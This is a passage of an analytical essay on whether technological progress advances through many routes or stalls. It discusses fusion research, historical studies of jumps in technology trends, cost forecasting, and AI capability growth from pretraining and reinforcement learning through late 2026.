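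ITER concentrated the risk further because its members pooled their money for one machine that none of them wanted to pay for alone. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the machine to start up in 2016. As the delays grew, much of the world's public tokamak research was waiting for ITER. Pooling left nobody with a comparable backup, but it may still have been the right choice if the alternative was no large machine at all.

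The United States built NIF mainly to help maintain nuclear weapons without testing them, so its budget did not depend on the prospects for fusion power. The route that finally achieved a higher gain was therefore the one with the most independent funding. Similarly, the Navy's interest in submarines had kept work on thermal diffusion going during the war.

### Or was the next step simply hard?

NIF is also the best evidence for the rival explanation, that progress stopped because the physics became harder. The laboratory had its lasers by 2009 and hoped to reach ignition by 2012. In 2013 its best shots had a Q of about 0.01, and in early 2021 Q was still below 0.1. The lasers delivered 1.8 MJ in 2013 and 1.9 MJ in August 2021, when Q reached 0.69. Gain therefore rose roughly 70-fold almost entirely because researchers learned how to use a machine they already had. Tech Briefs' *NIF laser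 systems chief engineer to discuss historic fusion ignition achievement* attributes the 2022 success to better targets, better lasers and computer models that used machine learning.

That shot at least showed that the difficulty could be overcome. Kritcher (2023), who led the experiment's design, concludes in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* that nothing fundamental prevents a gain above 1 in the laboratory.

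The evidence on tokamaks is more mixed. Their progress had already slowed sharply before the American cuts of 1996, while JET and TFTR were running. TFTR's designers had hoped for break-even, but its best Q was 0.28. These facts support the view that hard physics caused the slowdown. But JET and TFTR, both built by the early 1980s, are the only tokamaks that have run on deuterium and tritium, so no experiment has tested whether a better machine would also have fallen short.

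For tokamaks, difficulty and lack of money are hard to separate as explanations for the delay. A larger plasma holds its heat longer, so the next step required a larger, more expensive machine, and governments were slow to fund it. For lasers, difficulty seems the better explanation, since the government had already paid for the machine. If a tokamak passed break-even soon after starting up, that would suggest that money and technology, more than gaps in knowledge, had caused most of the delay.

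### Materials and tritium

A power plant would face two other common obstacles, which did not cause the stall because experiments that last seconds can mostly avoid them. In the deuterium–tritium reaction, neutrons carry away 80% of the energy. They pass straight through a magnetic field and strike the wall, which must survive years of this bombardment as well as intense heat.

Tritium is scarce because half of it decays every 12.3 years. A plant with 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power would burn about 60 kilograms a year, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. The plant must therefore make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which produces tritium when it absorbs neutrons. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Some neutrons miss the lithium, so the plant also needs a material that multiplies them. No fusion machine has yet supplied itself with tritium.

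Nearly every design in the table must solve these engineering problems, and success with one design's plasma does not solve them for the others. Other fuels can partly avoid them, but at least one makes the physics problem harder. Deuterium and helium-3 release most of their energy as charged particles, but Wurzel and Hsu calculate that this fuel needs about 48 times the triple product of deuterium and tritium to break even on the energy the plasma absorbs.

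### What the triple product left out

For several decades the triple product was an excellent measure, because it let researchers compare machines of very different designs and its rise reflected real improvements in heating and controlling plasmas. It was less reliable near the goal. TFTR's record shot had a Q of only 0.16, while JET's best shot in 1997 had a triple product about 40% lower and a Q almost four times as high. TFTR had reached a temperature of more than 40 keV, well above the most useful range, and the extra temperature inflated the triple product without a matching gain in energy. Wurzel and Hsu warn that density and confinement time can make up for each other but temperature cannot replace either.

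For laser fusion, the triple product no longer measures progress after ignition, because burning fuel flies apart sooner and so has a shorter confinement time. NIF's August 2021 shot had a slightly lower triple product than its best 2017 shot but released about 25 times as much energy. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop plotting NIF's triple product at that point and compare later shots by Q.

Neither number includes cost or reliability. MeteoWeb's *Raggi gamma ed elettroni da laser* (2026) quotes a physicist who estimates that each NIF test costs about $1 million, and the record shot released 2.4 kilowatt-hours of heat. A laser plant with a Q of 100 and pulses like NIF's would need about five shots a second to produce a gigawatt of fusion power. It would use more than 400,000 targets a day, so each would have to be extremely cheap. Inertia Enterprises (2026), a company that hopes to build such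 plants, has hired Livermore's scientists to help develop ways to make targets quickly.

The design with the best physics results may therefore not be the most commercially successful. In 2021 Wurzel and Hsu noted that most private fusion companies had chosen designs with lower triple products because they expected those designs to be cheaper or more acceptable to the public. It is still unknown whether the designs will remain cheaper through the slow approach to break-even.

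### Old routes with new money

Private investors have now relieved some of the shortage of money. World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025) reports an annual industry survey in which 53 companies had raised $2.64 billion in the year to July 2025. Over the following year, 56 companies raised $4.48 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Funding grew by 70% while the number of companies barely changed. Most of the designs are also old, since researchers were already testing pinches in the 1950s and stellarators and tokamaks in the 1960s. The new money seems to have eased a shortage that held back the existing designs, much more than it added new ones.

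New magnets have relieved another part of it. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is building a tokamak called SPARC with *high-temperature superconductors*, materials that carry large currents without resistance and can produce stronger fields than those in older magnets. A stronger field can hold a denser plasma in a smaller machine. In Wurzel and Hsu's projections, SPARC has four times ITER's density and about a fifth of its confinement time, which gives a triple product of 6,200 compared with ITER's 7,400. The company has raised $4 billion for all its work, less than a sixth of ITER's cost. Such magnets could also make stellarators and mirrors cheaper, but they don't help laser fusion.

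SPARC has not run yet. POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports SPARC was about 80% complete in July 2026, with no announced completion date. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says its planned power plant, ARC, would turn 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts of net electricity, though some of the physics still needs data from SPARC.

Computing has helped several designs too. Models were used for NIF's targets, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a simulated copy of SPARC with the chipmaker Nvidia and the engineering company Siemens. Its chief executive predicts in POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy* that this will compress years of experiments into weeks, but the simulation still has to match a working machine.

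Other companies have reported records in 2026, most of them for a single requirement. Helion's Polaris machine reached 150 million °C in January and became the first private machine to produce measurable deuterium–tritium fusion, according to POWER's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment*. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports that General Fusion, which compresses plasma mechanically, passed 1 keV in October. Proctor (2026), in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*, describes a shot that released 1.27 trillion neutrons. NIF's best shot released more than two million times as many. Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, on Commonwealth Fusion Systems' blog, that NIF was still the only machine to have passed break-even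 as of August 2026.

Reliance on private money could cause many fusion companies to fail together. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has received about 30% of the capital raised by the industry, so a disappointing result from SPARC could discourage investment even in designs that share none of its physics. Missed deadlines could also discourage investors, since about 70% of fusion companies still expect the private industry to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026). Chinese public and state-directed funding, which POWER estimates at between $6.5 billion and $13 billion, offers some protection because it does not depend on the same investors.

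## How often progress jumps: studies of many technologies at once

Solar cells became cheaper for decades without any large jump, whereas in August 2021 one shot at the National Ignition Facility released almost eight times as much energy as the previous best. People can therefore pick examples to argue either that technology advances smoothly or that it doesn't. Studies that apply one method to many technologies leave less room for such selection, though the researchers still choose which technologies to include.

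### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI is likely to develop, has collected records such as the tallest structure and the fastest Atlantic crossing. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in these records by how many years early it came.

Suppose the last recorded value was 600 units, five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. The trend predicts 610 units by now, but a new machine reaches 800, which is 190 units more. At the old rate, those 190 units would have taken 95 years, so the jump is 95 years.

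AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. A researcher also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out. The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* does not count it as a jump when a record stays flat for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once.

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by offering a bounty, and found usable data for 38 trends:

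| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 100 years, from a clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

On average, the large and clear jumps supplied 14% of the total progress in a trend. The other 86% includes smaller jumps and less clear ones as well as small gains. The average combines 26 trends that had no large, clear jump with a few, such as the power of explosives, in which one event supplied nearly all the progress. AI Impacts treats its frequencies of jumps as a loose upper bound, because people had suggested these technologies as likely to have jumped.

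The 38 trends are also not separate pieces of evidence, because four of them measure tall structures in different ways and three concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

### Ten large jumps

Grace (2020) describes the ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history*: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

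Some of these jumps owed more to a decision to spend money than to a new ability. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but had not been worth building, because it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable was a real advance, but only for short messages. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. For a message of 140 characters, the cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend.

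Jumps were most common in measures that were not the main point of the technology. Sixteen trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers the plausible explanation that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find plenty of small ones. The comparison fits this, although a few trends in ships and buildings contribute a great many of the jumps.

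Nuclear weapons show how much the size of a jump depends on the measure used. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress on the earlier trend, or more than 3,000 years if other curves are fitted to that trend.

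The same page reports no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate to match a ton of TNT cost about $5,600. In 1946 each additional atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of explosive power, or $111,000 once the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by then. These figures are rough because the cost of an additional bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission guessed $25 million, and the prices for conventional explosives leave out the rest of the bomb.

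Both results can be right because they use different measures. Power per dollar mattered to those paying for the bombs, and power per weight determined how much damage a single aircraft could do to a city. On a third measure, uranium enrichment, the project advanced through a series of partial gains. A forecaster therefore has to decide which measure matters before asking whether it is likely to jump.

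AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet picture-labelling contest, mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every team in the two previous years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates a jump of three years from the error rate, four from its logarithm and six from its reciprocal, all less than ten years.

This is weak evidence of smooth progress, because two earlier contests barely make a trend. The ten-year test was also nearly impossible to pass when progress was measured by the plain error rate. Based on the three-year estimate, the error rate had been falling by about two percentage points a year, so a ten-year jump would have required a program that made almost no mistakes.

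### Breakthroughs that changed the later rate

Some breakthroughs also changed how fast the record rose afterwards. Superconductors work only when they are very cold. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest temperature at which any known superconductor worked rose from about 4 to 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), or 0.41 kelvin a year. The leading theory had appeared to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 a new ceramic worked at 93 kelvin, a jump equal to about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the average rise after that at 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the earlier rate.

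Aircraft speed records changed in a similar way. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, broke the record in 1956 by 19 years' worth of progress. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record rose by 16 miles per hour per year before that flight and by 129 per year from then until 1965.

Grace found a sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change came with a jump. She infers that a jump suggests more fast progress will follow, but warns that she made this observation quickly and it needs checking.

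AI Impacts' method probably produces part of the link. When progress speeds up, the method keeps using the old rate until the faster one has lasted for a couple of records, so the start of a much faster period is likely to count as a jump. The faster rate may not last. Egyptian builders went from the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, to a pyramid of 146.5 metres within about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

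### Which curve the trend was on

The size of a jump also depends on what the researcher thinks would have happened without it. AI Impacts normally extended past progress as a straight line or an exponential, which grows by a constant percentage a year. Measured against those curves, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped ahead by 10 to 100 years of expected progress eleven times between 1637 and 1876.

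AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* also fits a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity by a fixed date, here around 1869. All eleven jumps disappear when measured against this curve. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship launched in 1858 with about six times the volume of any other ship afloat, is 416 years ahead of the exponential but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola. No ship launched that year could have been further ahead, since the hyperbola predicts ships of unlimited size 11 years later.

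The answer also depends on the measure. In *Discontinuous Progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere used length as the measure and found a jump of about 40 years.

The hyperbola fits the warships well but would have been a very poor forecast. The *Great Eastern* lost money and never filled its holds, and no one built a larger ship for about forty years. Calling it a large jump therefore seems reasonable, although the exact figure of 416 years means very little.

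### A less selective sample

Sempere later tried to estimate how common jumps are among technologies that weren't chosen because they had jumped. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had jumped. He concluded that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the sample. He guessed that a third of those 12, or 8% of the sample, would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests.

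A researcher from AI Impacts checked that guess against the technologies both studies covered. Sempere rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts found large, clear jumps in three of those seven. Seven cases are too few to settle the matter. If they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 80%, which would put between one and ten of Sempere's 50 technologies in the strict category.

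The same researcher pointed out that some entries on the list are very broad, such as robotics, and others narrow, such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it is likely to include a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare in each of them. This seems to be the more serious problem, because a jump in one part of robotics may not matter to robotics as a whole, and a rate for broad fields overstates the chance of a jump in any one device.

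Another reader rejected the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight a historian can find some number that rose smoothly before almost any upheaval, including the Industrial Revolution. He thought it more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for people outside the field, and gave the example of how European ships looked to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he hadn't smoothed anything away. For instance, he had counted radar as a jump even though it improved steadily through several versions during the war. His reply addresses the charge of bias but not whether the effects were sudden for outsiders.

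Sempere also estimated the yearly chance of a big jump. Excluding printing, the technologies that made one did so an average of 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. He took this to imply a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that will jump at some point. He expected only about a tenth of technologies to make a large, clear jump, so the chance for a technology picked at random would be about 0.1% a year.

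### How far cost trends can be trusted

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well ordinary trends predict a technology's later costs. They collected the costs of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They then forecast costs using only the data available up to a given past year, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

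Of the six formulas tested, the experience curve did best. A generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year, came close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that their forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so when both give the same answer, the second adds little evidence.

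Forecast errors grow quickly with the number of years ahead. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of about a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of more than a factor of five (0.4 to 11 cents).

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain this growth by treating each technology's cost as a steady decline plus random shocks that never fade. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error of a forecast is proportional to

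*t* + *t*²/*m*

where *t* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from getting the trend itself slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With five years of changes to learn from, a typical error ten years ahead is five times as large as one a year ahead. With 33 years, it is 3.6 times as large.

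The model was tested on 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Once the model allowed for good and bad years to come in runs, its predictions matched the errors well.

Solar prices since 2013 provide a further test of Farmer and Lafond's method. Their data ended that year, when modules cost 82 cents a watt. For 2025, the method gives a central forecast of about 25 cents and a 95% range from about 5 cents to $1.25, in 2013 dollars. The actual price was 9 cents, or between 6 and 7 cents in 2013 dollars, which is near the bottom of the range. Manufacturers were selling at a loss at the time.

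These results make technological progress look more dependable than it is, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. One of those was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They chose which technologies to drop using each one's full record, including the years they then forecast, so a forecaster at the time could not have known which to leave out. The data also begin only once there is something to sell or produce, so they can't show how long a technology like fusion takes to reach that point.

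Steady progress can still be very fast. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) cites earlier work that found rates of improvement from 3% to 65% a year across 28 areas of technology. At 65% a year, performance rises about 150-fold in a decade without any jump. More recently, Singh, Triulzi and Magee used patents to predict rates for every area of technology and again found very large differences, according to Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021).

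### Smooth totals and long pauses

Steady progress can come from a succession of different methods. *The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends such as Moore's law as many overlapping S-curves. Each method improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and overall progress continues if the next method takes over in time. This is good evidence that new methods can prevent a stall, at least in an industry that can afford to prepare the next one before the current one runs out of room to improve.

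The next method often arrives only after progress has stalled. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines 11 long records and finds 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, separated or followed by 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. The superconducting record, for example, stayed nearly flat for 27 years after 1988. Lasers raised the greatest intensity of artificial light by a factor of ten billion in 16 years, but the record then did not rise for 19 years.

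Most of these records count the best result by any method, so a plateau means that every route had stopped advancing on that measure. The thirty years without a new tokamak record are longer than the average plateau but not exceptional. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye. It chose the records as examples of progress stopping, so they can't show how common plateaus are. The average length is probably too low, because several plateaus were still going when the data ended. Some plateaus also reflect a lack of interest. For example, the altitude record for people did not change between 1970 and 2023, and no crew went to the Moon in the last fifty of those years.

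### Using the base rate for something new

Large jumps seem to be uncommon but not extremely rare. Sempere's sample suggests that between 8% and 24% of technologies have had one. The share was 32% among AI Impacts' trends, which were chosen to find jumps. A forecaster therefore needs evidence about a specific new technology to treat a jump in it as nearly impossible or nearly certain.

The base rate can't provide evidence about a particular technology, and it may have little influence on a forecast once someone has that evidence. Sempere started from about a 10% chance of a large, clear jump and raised it to 30% for AI, though he admitted that he hadn't done so in a principled way. The 20-point increase came from arguments specific to AI, so those arguments affect his estimate more than the data on 50 technologies does.

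Counting jumps in performance also misses sudden changes in use. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner a few years later, but it could travel only hundreds of feet. Aircraft gained both speed and range over the next 16 years. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop Atlantic crossing in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped by about 350 years of progress at the previous rate, although no aircraft had made a comparable leap over earlier aircraft.

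Missiles crossed a similar threshold in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts fast enough, at around 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic route. The first one able to make the crossing therefore had to be far faster than any aircraft. It cut the minimum time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this. But that forecast depended on knowing the width of the Atlantic, and for a technology that has never existed, people may have an excellent record of its inputs without knowing how much those inputs must improve before it works.

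## AI since 2012: what happened when one method slowed

AI researchers have detailed records of computing power and test scores, but nobody knows what level of either would mean human-level AI. The field is still a good test of the many-routes claim, because its main method seemed to slow in late 2024 and developers had other methods to turn to.

The main method, *neural networks*, was once a minority route. Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many numerical connections. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early one in 1958, but in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that the simplest kind could not learn some basic patterns. Most researchers preferred programs that followed hand-written rules, but these also disappointed funders, who cut AI budgets in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s. Neural networks had a revival in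 the 1980s, then lost ground to statistical methods that worked better on the small data sets of the time. A few groups carried on, some with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which started a programme under Geoffrey Hinton in 2004.

Neural networks had been held back mostly by a lack of data and computing power, and other people supplied both for their own reasons. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students trained AlexNet on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics chips made for video games. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years, although the result was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend by AI Impacts' measure.

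An observer in 2000 could reasonably have concluded that neural networks were blocked. Progress was waiting on inputs, and such a delay is hard to distinguish from a dead end until it ends. By the early 2020s, nearly all leading systems used one kind of neural network, the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced in 2017. AI had gone from several competing routes to roughly one, much as solar power had with silicon.

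### Three sources of growth

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, divides the growth of effective compute into three parts. Better hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. Spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, or 11.25-fold growth a year, which the report rounds down to ten.

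Because the gains multiply, the fair way to compare them is on a logarithmic scale, which counts how many tenfold gains arrive in a given time:

| What stops improving | Yearly growth that remains | Share of the old pace | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.25-fold | 100% | 2.9 |
| Hardware | 7.5-fold | 83% | 3.4 |
| Investment (spending stays level) | 4.5-fold | 62% | 4.6 |
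| Algorithms | 3.75-fold | 55% | 5.2 |
| Investment and algorithms | 1.5-fold | 17% | 17 |

Losing any one source would slow progress without stopping it if the others continued as before, but it is doubtful that they would. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithmic improvements help more as training runs get larger. In his invented example, a design that uses only part of the network at a time saves about 10% in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If spending stopped growing, some of these gains would never appear. If algorithmic progress fell from threefold to twofold a year as a result, effective compute would grow threefold a year. That is 45% of the old pace, compared with 62% if algorithmic progress had stayed at threefold.

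The label "algorithms" is also loose, because it covers better data as well as better models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague trained small models using the best public methods and data from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is well below Genewein and colleagues' figure of threefold a year, perhaps because the largest training run used 10¹⁹ operations, too few to show improvements that depend on scale.

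Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote an influential 2020 paper on how language models improve with scale. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that were the most capable anywhere at the time. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

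In Genewein and colleagues' main estimate, algorithms supply only 45% of the growth, so "dominated" is a stronger claim than theirs. They also cite research that puts algorithmic gains at sixfold a year, which would raise algorithms' share to 58%. But Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments use so much of it. Some of companies' algorithmic progress therefore depends on their spending on hardware, and a freeze in that spending would probably slow this progress after a delay.

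Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the algorithmic gains to many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. They also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, even without extra investment. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Unlike in fusion, small gains in AI can therefore be useful even if the best models stop improving.

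### The slowdown in pretraining

Developers make a large language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous collection of text. The *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Until 2024, companies improved their models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more data.

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg all reported that the newest large models at OpenAI and other companies were improving less than their developers had hoped. Outsiders could not check this properly until OpenAI published its models' losses two years later in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. 机器之心 reports 0.902 for o3, a model from April 2025, so the loss had barely moved in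 two years. Anthropic's figures, which use different data and can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, show a loss of 0.279 for three successive models between June 2024 and February 2025.

The press reports were therefore broadly right, though larger pretraining runs were still improving models, but slowly. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much larger model released in February 2025, reached a loss of 0.876. Other methods had begun to give larger gains.

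One was *reinforcement learning* on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Another was longer *reasoning*, in which the model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, using more computing power per question. The third was turning models into *agents*. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes software that breaks a large project into tasks a model can handle, which lets the model write programs or prepare presentations.

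The *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a rough measure of the gains by combining scores from many tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127. The reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but score 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scores only 137.

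These figures don't separate reinforcement learning from longer reasoning, because developers introduced them together. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has the same difficulty. Epoch AI, the research group that published it and maintains the index, tested four measures for acceleration and found strong evidence of it on three. The best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as the one for older models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

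Those results come with two cautions. The three faster measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The dates also fit only loosely, because Epoch AI places the change in its main index in April 2024, about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

### A second route or an addition to the first?

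Reinforcement learning as companies now practise it starts from a pretrained model and could not work without one, so it is not a separate route. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* describes it as a way of generating good training data, which works only if the model already has some chance of finding the right answer.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With 500 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 100 tries on average has a 99% chance of producing a solution to learn from, compared with 0.5% for a model that succeeds once in 100,000. Better pretraining can raise the success rate from the lower level to the higher one. Reaching the same 99% chance through extra attempts alone would take about 500,000 attempts per problem, which is too many to be practical.

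In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*, Pachocki doubts whether pretraining and reinforcement learning are separate stages. His 2026 post describes the later methods mostly as ways of drawing out abilities that pretraining created. Kaplan puts more weight on reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes him as saying that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

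The two views are compatible. Reinforcement learning depended on pretraining having already succeeded, but for at least a year or two it could make progress without further improvements in pretraining. This made it a good backup against a slowdown in pretraining, though it would not have helped if pretraining had failed at the start.

The losses and index scores that 机器之心 reports make it possible to compare periods when pretraining was flat with periods when it was improving:

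| Models | Period | Pretraining loss | Index score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024–February 2025 | 0.279 to 0.279 | 130 to 140.5 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 5.5 | February 2025–September 2026 | 0.279 to 0.243 | 140.5 to 177.4 | 23 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | May 2024–April 2025 | 0.904 to 0.902 | 127 to 149 | 24 |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra | April 2025–November 2026 | 0.902 to 0.761 | 149 to 176.4 | 17 |

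Over these periods scores rose by between 16 and 24 points a year, whichever method was producing the gains. This is consistent with the many-routes claim if methods take over from one another. But if their gains simply added up, progress should have been fastest when both methods were improving, and OpenAI's progress was slower then. Perhaps reinforcement learning was giving smaller gains by 2026 and pretraining made up the difference. The index may also hide an acceleration, because a point near 175 may not represent the same amount of progress as a point near 130.

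The return of pretraining was abrupt. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Their employer, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has since offered a hypothesis for why the index shows no matching break. Models may differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss doesn't measure (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

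OpenAI credits the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to AI's own contributions. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, argues more specifically that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the flat line from 2023 to 2025 hid much partial progress, and anyone who watched only released models would have underestimated how close pretraining was to recovering.

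The data have weaknesses. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. The blogger thezvi, who reports Ord's concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but accepts that it is possible. He also reads the data as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what happened after pretraining.

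### Where AI stood in late 2026

By most measures progress had not slowed by the end of 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Public measures agree on the direction but trace very different curves:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
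| Capabilities index, Anthropic's version | 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) | 179.4 (Claude Fable 5.2, autumn 2026) |
| METR's task length | 30 seconds (GPT-3.5, 2022) | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, autumn 2026) |

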